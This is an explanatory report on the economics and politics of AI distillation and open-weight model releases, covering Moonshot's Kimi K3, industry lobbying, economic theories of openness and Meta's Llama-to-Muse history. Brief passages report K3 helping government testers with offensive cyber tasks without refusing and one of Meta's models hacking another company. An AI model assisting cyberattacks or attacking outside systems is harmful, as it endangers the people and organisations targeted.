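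The US government has tried to separate ordinary distillation from covert copying. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July the administration accused Moonshot of covert copying but defended open-weight models and called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. At talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

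On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction instead of broad restrictions. Some of them have a commercial interest in this position, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Meta has released open models. Lambert argued in *The Distillation Panic* (2026) that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard method with fraud and could lead to laws that hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

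Amodei replied that he agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted measures. He wanted the government to deter industrial-scale distillation and keep advanced chips out of China, but he opposed a ban on open-weight models. The two sides were closer than they appeared in public, though they differed over how urgent enforcement was. Neither said exactly how much collection should count as industrial scale.

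### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is certainly true of filters and monitoring, which run on the teacher's servers and are not copied to the student. But a student can learn to refuse requests if its training data includes refusals, though a company looking for coding skill has little reason to collect them.

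Developers can use distillation to copy another model's restrictions if they want them. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek collected Claude's careful replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders so that it could train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 helped with offensive cyber tasks without refusing. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't show that distillation was the cause, because Moonshot could have omitted safeguards from a model trained entirely on its own data. Nobody has published a comparison of otherwise similar models trained with and without distillation to settle the question.

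The teacher's safeguards may also keep some dangerous skills from the student. K3 did much worse on the cyber tests than on general benchmarks, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters had blocked the answers it would have needed to learn from. Mowshowitz quotes other observers who thought K3 might reason less well, or that Moonshot might have held back its cyber skills during training. Even if the filters did help, Mowshowitz expects many cyber skills to transfer, because finding flaws in programs draws on much the same abilities as writing programs.

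## Open release: giving away weights to earn money elsewhere

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives away much more of the model's value than rivals get through distillation without its consent, and it can't take the files back. Many of the companies that publish weights are trying to make a profit, so they must expect to earn money elsewhere or think they have little to lose.

Economists studied the same puzzle when software companies began publishing their source code in the 1990s. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued that a company gains by releasing code it owns only if the release raises its profit on a complementary product by more than it would have made by selling the code. They compared this to giving away razors to sell more blades. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released software that helped programmers adapt the free operating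 system Linux to its computers, and could then sell consulting services to the people who used it.

### When giving a model away pays

In the lead-time formula, a developer that sells access earns *M* × *L* + *m* × (*T* − *L*) − *F*, which is its gross profit before and after a rival catches up, minus the cost of developing the model. For open release, let *C* be the extra profit that publishing the weights brings to the firm's other businesses, including anything it still earns by hosting the model itself. (Winter used the same letter for the cost of an invention.) The profit from open release is then:

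profit = *C* − *F*

The firm spends *F* either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Open release is the better choice when:

*C* > *M* × *L* + *m* × (*T* − *L*)

The table applies this to four imaginary firms that each sell a model for 12 months. The two leaders earn $400 million a month while they are ahead and $100 million a month afterwards, as in the earlier example. The two laggards never lead, and their models would bring in only $20 million a month.

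| Developer | Lead time | Gross profit from selling access | *C* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that sells only models | 6 months | $3 billion | $300 million | Paid access |
| Leader with a large cloud business | 6 months | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | Paid access |
| Laggard that sells only models | None | $240 million | $300 million | Open release |
| Laggard that also sells chips | None | $240 million | $2.5 billion | Open release |

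The leader with a cloud business would do better to publish if it expected its lead to last less than about 4.3 months. The laggard that sells only models should publish because its gain, though small, is more than it gives up. But it makes a profit only if the model cost less than $300 million to develop. Otherwise, open release only reduces its loss, and the firm needs patient investors or a government to keep it going.

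Lerner and Tirole thought companies were most tempted to publish when they were too small to compete or were falling behind the leader. The economists Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes modelled firms that can open part of a product, and also found that those with low-quality products were generally more likely to do so. In their model, two competitors with products of similar quality choose different business models to set themselves apart, so a company close to the leader might publish partly because the leader does not.

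Companies rarely publish everything. Economists call sharing part of a technology and keeping the rest secret "selective revealing". An AI developer does this when it publishes a model's weights but not its training data or methods. Henkel (2006), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, studied companies that put Linux inside their devices and voluntarily shared their improvements, even with competitors. To explain this, he modelled two rivals that need the same two technologies but differ in how much each technology matters to them.

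### How the money comes back

Open release most directly benefits a company that sells something used alongside the model, such as computing. Suppose a customer pays $10 for a batch of AI work, of which $6 covers computing and $4 goes to the model's developer. If an equally good model becomes free, the price falls to $6. A customer that still spends $10 can now buy two-thirds more work, and the whole $10 goes to whoever supplies the computing. Demirer and colleagues estimated that customers respond to small price cuts in roughly this way, keeping their total spending about the same.

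All sellers of computing share that gain, including those that paid nothing towards the model. Lerner and Tirole expected this free-riding to limit what companies would spend on free software, unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium to share the cost. Free-riding is less of a problem for a company that dominates its market, because it gets most of the extra demand itself.

Open release can also take revenue away from rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters had built a document-review model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for work it had previously given to Claude. Anthropic lost that work, but Alibaba did not necessarily earn anything from it. A rival's loss adds to *C* only if it helps the firm that published the model, for example by leaving the rival with less to spend on its next model.

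A widely used free model may become a standard that programmers write tools for. Lerner and Tirole describe an "alumni effect", in which students learn free software at university and already know it when companies hire them. They also note that visible work attracts talented people but makes them easier for competitors to poach. Apple stopped crediting its key programmers partly for that reason.

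Outsiders help AI developers less directly than they helped Linux. Programmers could improve Linux's own code, whereas people who fine-tune a published model mostly produce separate versions. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, argue that the original developer can still learn from the methods, data and fault reports of people who fine-tune its model when it trains the next one. They counted how many developers on the hosting site Hugging Face built on each of 95 open models between July 2023 and October 2025. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI.

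Jamison and Yu estimated that the immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness, and attributed the rest to the expected value of better future models. When 100 more developers built on a model, its successor scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but this estimate is statistically weak and comes from only 62 pairs of models. They also assumed that companies chose the most profitable degree of openness, so they counted any cost that the immediate benefits didn't cover as long-run value, whether or not the companies ever collect it.

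Jamison and Yu's results on adoption fit the theory about laggards. Openness attracted more developers to weak models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and disappeared at a score of about 0.43, well above the median of 0.17. They suggest that few users can afford to run the best models on their own machines, so being able to download them is worth less.

A company can also publish weights to win customers who don't trust it with their data. Some businesses will not send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers, according to Interconnected, but they may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers.

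### Selling chips and cloud services

Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that open models could increase chip sales by spreading the use of AI. Nvidia also publishes its own models. It probably gives up little revenue by doing so, since its Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's internal coding test, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent.

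Amazon published those results on 1 December 2026 along with its own open-weight model, Ergo, which solved 65.4 per cent. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2 per cent and Opus 5.5 71.3 per cent. Amazon (2026) explained that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that they particularly wanted a model from an American provider.

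Those customers may still rent Amazon's machines, because Amazon tuned Ergo for its own Trainium chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the model produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud, and that it was unclear how easily companies could initially run it elsewhere. Amazon also sells Claude and GPT through its cloud, but Ergo is cheaper, and Amazon doesn't have to share the revenue from it with Anthropic or OpenAI.

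Alibaba owns China's leading cloud business and has published many Qwen models, but Interconnected reports that it has also tried offering the most advanced version only on its own cloud. This fits the theory, since customers are most likely to pay for the best model. The free models don't always bring customers to Alibaba. Airbnb had never paid a Chinese developer, but it runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, where they handle about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

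### Developers that are behind

Moonshot began with a closed model. Hardly anyone used it, so the company decided to publish the weights of later models, and programmers in other countries gradually adopted Kimi because it was cheap and good at coding. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Interconnected's account fits the lagging developer in the table, which loses little by publishing its weights.

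Moonshot also didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3. It suspended new subscriptions after demand surged within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. A company loses nothing when another host serves customers it couldn't serve itself, and it may gain if the host shares the revenue.

Customers in China are also a poor source of income. In June, Fortune (2026) described Chinese firms as reluctant to pay for software they could build themselves, and put the country's software market at about a quarter the size of America's. DeepSeek faces the same home market, along with American restrictions on chip exports. It can still sell access to its models through its own platform after publishing the weights, but other hosts can charge less for the same models.

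The French company Mistral makes money by deploying models for businesses. Its Large 4 model solved 39.4 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's internal test, well below the best closed models. Mistral therefore probably earns more by helping customers adapt and run the model than it could by charging for the model alone.

Although OpenAI is a leading developer, it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. Chinese competitors had already pushed down the price of mid-range models, so OpenAI probably gave up little revenue. It could also reach customers who needed to keep their data on their own machines, some of whom might later pay for GPT-5.

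### Licences that keep part of the revenue

Some developers publish their weights but use the licence to claim a share of what other companies earn from them.

| Model | Main free uses | What the developer reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | All uses, including hosting | Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Internal use, and most products with the model built in | Larger hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the name |
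| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Running, modifying and sharing the model, under a usage policy | Larger hosting companies need an agreement with Amazon |
| OpenAI gpt-oss (August 2025) | Commercial use, including hosting | No share of revenue |

Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to language models to get a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Willison (2026) traces how the licence changed from K2 to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Amazon's licence sets the same figure, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

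When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Competition should have pushed the hosts' prices lower, so they may have been paying Moonshot a share, or they may simply have copied its price list on the first day.

Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to receive up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report relayed in People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot would not have to supply any chips under these terms, which make open release look much more like paid access.

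The contracts also expose Moonshot to American regulators. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, argues that courts might treat a download as an exchange of information that the government can't easily prohibit. But a contract to share revenue is plainly a business transaction, so the government could block it or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

### Who signed the July letter

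The July 2026 letter that defended distillation also urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Most of its 25 initial signatories stood to gain from cheap models.

| What they sell | First signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers or cloud computing | Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Microsoft | More demand for computing |
| Software that uses AI | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | A cheaper input |
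| Open models, or a place to share them | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to continue their business |
| Money for start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the companies they back |

The other signatories included Meta, which sells advertising, and two long-standing supporters of open software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the Nvidia-backed letter, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The new signatories included the chip makers AMD and Intel, many companies that host open models for a fee, and DoorDash, which uses Chinese open models.

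OpenAI and Google also signed within days, although both mostly sell access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. That fits Nvidia and partly fits Google, which also sells cloud computing. It doesn't explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, since both depend on selling access.

OpenAI may have given up very little by signing the letter, which does not commit anyone to publishing a model. It had already released gpt-oss and may want to release more, and it may also have wanted goodwill from customers and politicians. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers can't take back increasingly capable models once they are public. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its models closed, so we can't tell from its absence which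 reason mattered more.

### Is open release a Chinese state strategy?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the investigation began in April and focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairs concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open model matches them on both price and performance.

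They also described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state academy researchers who wrote about combining cheap exports with an ecosystem that is hard to leave. It adds that state investment funds and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. This support would explain how a developer whose *C* does not cover its costs can keep publishing weights.

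State support and ordinary commercial motives can both contribute to an open release. Moonshot had a business reason to publish its weights after its closed model failed. The report treats new licences that charge large commercial users as a sign that China has begun to make money from its open models, but Amazon put a very similar clause in Ergo's licence. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the Chinese approach to an American one, in which Google gave away email and Facebook gave away a social network to earn money from users' attention.

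*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. If the government funded open models, American developers could publish them without earning back the full cost.

Beijing's position is mixed. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised China still allowed a company to publish a model as capable as K3. But the government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Such a restriction could stop a company from publishing its next model but could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

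### Motives beyond profit, and who keeps the power

Profit doesn't explain every open release. Lerner and Tirole trace the free software movement partly to the programmer Richard Stallman, who could not improve a printer program because Xerox refused to release its code. Many people still publish software because they want others to be able to study and repair it. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found the same commitment among contributors to open AI projects, and identified a handful of non-commercial projects that publish as much as they can. Researchers inside companies may share these values, but a company is unlikely to let them release a model it can't afford to give away.

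Widder and colleagues doubt that openness alone will make the industry less concentrated. Programmers could work on much of the older free software on an ordinary computer, but training a large AI model takes computing power that few companies own, and running one for many customers is also expensive. They argue that large companies use openness to set technical standards, benefit from unpaid work and lobby for exemptions from regulation.

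Later events support part of this criticism. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so most businesses will have to rent machines to run them, often from the same cloud companies that already dominated. But open models have weakened the companies that sell closed ones. The legal software firm Harvey, which OpenAI has backed, built its Tenet model on K3 and says Tenet outperformed leading American models. Harvey can now bargain with OpenAI or leave it, though it still has to pay somebody for computing. Teece's framework predicts this result for an invention that is easy to copy but needs specialised assets.

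## Why developers switch between open and closed

A developer can decide whether to publish a model by comparing the revenue from selling access with *C*, the extra profit that open release brings to its other businesses. This comparison explains a single release, but companies also switch between open and closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, kept its next flagship model closed in April 2026, and was publishing weights again by August.

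### A theory of fees, openness and learning

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses a developer's choices over two periods. The developer sells a model to a customer, such as the maker of a coding tool, who adapts it into an application for the public. A rival developer then arrives with an equally capable model.

1. The developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be.
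2. The customer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. The better the application, the more people use it.
3. The rival enters, and both developers offer terms for the second period. The rival always charges the low fee.
4. The customer stays or switches, and adapts the model it has chosen.

Openness covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. The fee is what users pay to run the model on the developer's own service. A developer can therefore release a model openly and still charge for running it, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

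In the first period, openness makes it cheaper for the customer to adapt the model, so the customer builds a better application and pays for more use. In the second period, openness helps the rival, because the customer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with the rival's model.

Experience, by contrast, discourages switching. A team that has worked with one model for a year knows where it fails and which instructions work well with it, and has built its tests around it. Much of that knowledge is of little use with another family of models, so the team has a reason to stay even if no contract requires it. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel.

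In the first period, the customer's cost of adapting the model is:

cost = *cQ*₁² / (1 + *η*₁)

*Q*₁ is the quality of the application, which in this theory also equals the amount of use. *c* sets the general level of costs, and *η*₁ (eta) is the developer's openness. In the second period, both developers open their models fully, since no further rival is coming, and the first developer has to match the rival's low fee. Only two differences remain. Experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *k* is the strength of learning, and the developer's earlier openness divides the cost of switching by 1 + *η*₁. The customer therefore stays if:

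*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

A developer that wants to keep its customer can be less open, which lowers the right-hand side. It can also charge less at first, so that the customer uses the model more and learns more about it.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues show that the developer has to compare only three strategies.

Under **Harvest**, the developer opens the model fully and charges the high fee. It earns as much as it can in the first period and accepts that the customer will then leave.

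Under **Defend**, the developer still charges the high fee but makes the model only as open as it can without losing the customer. The customer uses the model less at first but pays for it in both periods.

Under **Dominate**, the developer charges the low fee from the start. The customer uses the model heavily and gains so much experience that the developer can be fairly open, though not fully, and still keep the customer.

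The table shows the developer's total profit, calculated with one set of illustrative numbers from Xu and colleagues. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, *c* is 1, and openness can't exceed 1.5.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
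| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer loses the developer more revenue than it brings in. At *k* = 0.10, a developer that chose Defend would have to cut openness to 0.14. It would earn 3.6 in the first period instead of 7.8, and only 3.2 in the second.

At about *k* = 0.19, the second period becomes valuable enough to justify the sacrifice. The developer switches to Defend, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. As learning strengthens further, experience does more to keep the customer, so the developer can gradually raise openness to about 0.4. At about *k* = 0.24, it switches to Dominate, and openness jumps to 1.1. This fall and rise isn't inevitable, because with other numbers some of the strategies may never be the best choice.

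Nobody has measured *k* for a real AI product. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then setting them new tasks on that model and on a rival's. Savings on the familiar model would show how much the teams had learned, and savings on the rival's how much of that learning carried over. Counting the applications built on a model can't replace such a test, because a model may attract them by being better or better marketed.

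### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a government required full openness. A developer that would have chosen Harvest is already fully open, so nothing changes. One that would have chosen Defend has to open up but keeps charging the high fee, and total welfare rises. (Welfare here means the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to the public.)

The rule can do harm if the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate, charging little at first because it expected to keep the customer. With full openness it expects to lose the customer, so it raises the fee to earn more before the customer leaves. The higher fee may discourage adaptation by more than the extra openness encourages it. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the loss in the first period exceeds the gain in the second, when the customer can adapt the rival's model more cheaply.

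In the same illustration at *k* = 0.26, the requirement raises the first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the quality of the application falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, for a net loss of about 3 per cent. However, the trap exists only for values of *k* between about 0.257 and 0.267. The theory allows values from 0 to 0.267, so a full-openness rule does harm in less than 4 per cent of that range. That share doesn't measure how common the trap would be in practice, but it does make the trap a weak argument against openness rules in general.

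The trap can also disappear if a customer's tests and know-how work almost as well with the rival's model. The developer then gains little by charging a low fee to build up the customer's experience, because that experience also makes it easier for the customer to leave. Dominate may no longer be worthwhile, in which case the rule has no low-fee strategy to destroy. The trap can also disappear if published materials are less reusable. If rivals would otherwise stay out of the market, a rule that brings one in may raise welfare.

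Disclosure laws now in force in the European Union and California require documents about models, which is much less than the full openness in this theory. Confidential reports to a regulator may not help rivals at all.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. If a government pays part of the customer's bill for each unit of use, a developer that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. It then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and restricts openness, which leaves the customer worse off. Other developers may switch from Defend to Harvest, which benefits all three companies and the public if the cost to taxpayers is left out.

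Xu and colleagues leave misuse and safety out of their welfare calculation, which counts neither the harm from a dangerous capability spreading nor the benefit of outside researchers finding a fault. They also assume that rival models are equally capable and that the customer considers only the current period when deciding how much to invest in adaptation. A customer that looked ahead might avoid becoming dependent on one developer.

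### Less openness as models improve

Xu and colleagues hold ability constant, so they can't say whether a developer should close a model because it has become good. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) make ability central in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their theory, a developer chooses how much of a model to open, and a specialist company then improves it for a particular field. A developer that opens more of its model gets a smaller share of the revenue, but it gains reputation and avoids some of the cost of hosting.

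The developer opens a weak model partly to encourage the specialist to improve it, because the model earns little by itself. A strong model can earn subscription and licence fees without help, so the developer tends to close its model as performance rises, even when openness would bring considerable prestige. Qiu and colleagues compare this with actual releases and find that better models tend to have more closed components. Google, for example, publishes less capable models alongside its closed ones. This pattern fits the argument that lagging developers have less to lose from publishing.

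Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts that a developer will switch from open to closed when its model gets better. In Xu and colleagues' theory, a developer may switch even while its model's ability stays the same, because its customers have become worth keeping.

### Meta's releases from Llama to Muse

| Date | What Meta did | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Announced Llama | Approved researchers could apply for them, and they leaked on 3 March |
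| 18 July 2023 | Released Llama 2 | Published |
| July 2024 | Made its fullest case for open source | Llama weights remained public |
| 30 July 2025 | Hinted that it would not open every model | No new release |
| 8 April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark | Kept private |
| 10 August 2026 | Released Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Glimmer's published |
| 12 October 2026 | Launched Muse Wonder | Kept private |
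| 15 October 2026 | Released Muse Spark Open | Published |

Meta at first tried to have the leaked Llama weights taken down (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Less than five months after the leak, it offered Llama 2 to the public for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*).

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open source was necessary for a good future with AI because it would spread the benefits and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. He also pointed out that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models, so publishing Llama didn't reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's. Fortune (2025) contrasts his 2024 case for open source with his more guarded letter a year later.

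The 2025 letter still promised to share the benefits widely. But it said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (Bellan, 2025), a TechCrunch report, treated this as a change of policy.

Meta was rebuilding its AI business at the time. Critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4, its latest model, contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI. It made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's new AI group, Meta Superintelligence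 Labs, concentrated on models that the company could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April 2026, offered outside companies access to the model only through a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) considered this more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly. It then priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most comparable models, although *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run. Advertising revenue can cover losses that a company dependent on model sales could not sustain.

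On 10 August, Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) describes as designed to run on a laptop. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

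They took more than nine weeks. By then, Meta had already built Muse Spark 1.3 and launched a better set of models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced these models, its most capable, on 12 October, and developers could use them only through Meta's programming interface and its coding tool, Muse Code. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the promised version of Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The model has 816 billion parameters, and its licence lets many developers use it for free, with limits on commercial use.

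### Do the theories fit Meta?

The resemblance between Meta's path (open, then closed, then partly open with low prices) and Harvest, Defend and Dominate is mostly superficial. During the Llama years, Meta had no significant hosting business, so it was not collecting the high fee that defines Harvest. It also replaced Llama with a new family of models, although many programmers had spent years learning to work with Llama. A company trying to profit from its customers' experience would normally keep the family they knew. And Meta's models improved throughout, whereas the theory assumes constant ability.

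Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that owns the application built on its model, as Meta does with its assistant. This case fits Meta's business better, but makes the closure harder to explain. In their analysis, such a developer opens the model fully, because cheaper adaptation helps its own application and it has no outside customer to lose. However, they leave out rival applications, and Meta might reasonably worry that another company would use its best model to build a better assistant.

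Qiu and colleagues' theory more easily explains Meta's decision in October to publish an older model and sell access to a stronger one. It also fits Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April, if Meta thought the model was good enough to sell. But the theory covers only one developer releasing one model, so it can't explain why Spark 1.2 became worth publishing two months after Meta promised to do so. To explain that, we have to consider what else Meta had to sell.

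### Four explanations for the changes

| Explanation | Meta should publish when | Meta should hold back when |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial position | It earns little from access, or has a better model to sell | The model is its best and customers will pay for it |
| Safety | The model is below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards | Strangers could do serious harm by modifying the model |
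| Politics | It wants to support an argument it is making in Washington | Publishing would cause political trouble |
| Recruitment | The researchers it wants insist on open work | High pay or better computers matter more to them |

Commercial position explains most of the switches between open and closed. Meta gave Llama away when it had no model sales to protect, closed Muse Spark when it began building a business that charged for access, and opened Spark 1.2 only after it had Wonder to sell. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, but that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". Meta then withheld Spark 1.2's weights for just over two months.

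The commercial explanation fits Meta's behaviour in 2025 less well. Meta had fallen behind, which should have made it keener to release its models openly, but Zuckerberg began to prepare the public for closed ones. He may have been thinking of the stronger models that Meta had just paid to develop. If so, the explanation is harder to test, because it depends on what Meta expected to achieve as well as on its position at the time.

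A safety motive would also lead Meta to keep Wonder closed while publishing a weaker model. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wang mentioned both security and performance in connection with the October releases. Meta gave Spark Open additional safety training and said the model had met its thresholds for release. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria.

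But safety doesn't easily explain why Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed and then published a later version. The extra training could explain it if Meta had not been ready to protect the first one. The August promise also came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), when a developer guided mainly by caution would probably have waited.

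Meta's next decisions could help show whether it is keeping Wonder closed mainly for commercial or safety reasons. Publishing the weights soon after launching a better model, without a marked improvement in safeguards, would suggest commercial reasons, while keeping them closed long after customers have moved to other models would suggest safety.

Politics may have influenced the timing in August. American officials had spent weeks arguing about Kimi K3, and Meta had signed the July letter defending open weights. In his essay, Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on training data and distillation so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones. Such requests are more persuasive from a company that publishes models. However, in April, three months before the dispute over K3, Meta had already said it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. Politics doesn't easily explain the earlier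 retreat either. The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Zuckerberg published his more cautious letter a week later.

Recruitment is the weakest explanation for the changes. Meta's openness may well have attracted some researchers in the Llama years, but the company became more secretive during its most aggressive hiring campaign, which relied on very high pay. This suggests that Meta no longer considered openness necessary for recruitment, though it might have hired even more easily if it had stayed open.

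### How investors react to open and closed releases

Company decisions show what executives expect from a release. To learn what investors expect, Björkegren looked at the bond market. He started from a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that the interest rates, or yields, on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI releases. Nearly all the models in that study were closed.

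Bond yields matter here because they partly reflect what people expect of the future. If investors expect great abundance or human extinction, they have less reason to save for later decades, so long-term interest rates should rise. A fall in yields would suggest that investors now expect slower growth or think such extreme outcomes are less likely.

Björkegren added more open models and studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed. For each release, he followed yields from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 days after it. He started early because news can leak and continued afterward because investors may need time to understand a model. For example, Nvidia's shares lost a record $589 billion on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1.

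Many of these windows overlap, so a simple before-and-after comparison might credit one model with another's effect. Björkegren therefore used a statistical regression to estimate the average daily effects of open and closed releases together, while allowing for the general trend in yields. He then added up the daily effects.

| Change in 30-year yields over the window | Ordinary government bonds | Inflation-protected government bonds |
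|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | Down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | Down 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Open releases | Up 0.11 to 0.15 | Up 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

When he combined all 47 releases, the overall effect was close to zero. This helps resolve a puzzle in the earlier study, which implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, a very large drop when the average yield was about 4.25 per cent.

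The difference between open and closed releases is the most reliable result. It remained when Björkegren changed the length of the window, considered only 2023 and 2024, or controlled for other economic news. It also stood out from the differences he found when he repeatedly split the same release dates into two groups at random. The rise after open releases is less certain, because in several of these checks it was not clearly distinguishable from the ordinary movement of yields.

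Björkegren tested the main explanations other than the licence, because open models tend to be weaker than closed ones and many are Chinese. Neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best available model explained the difference, and yields reacted similarly to Chinese and other open models. Still, 47 releases are a small sample, and companies don't choose release dates at random. If open and closed developers tended to announce models at different points in the economic cycle, the bond market could have been reacting to something other than the releases.

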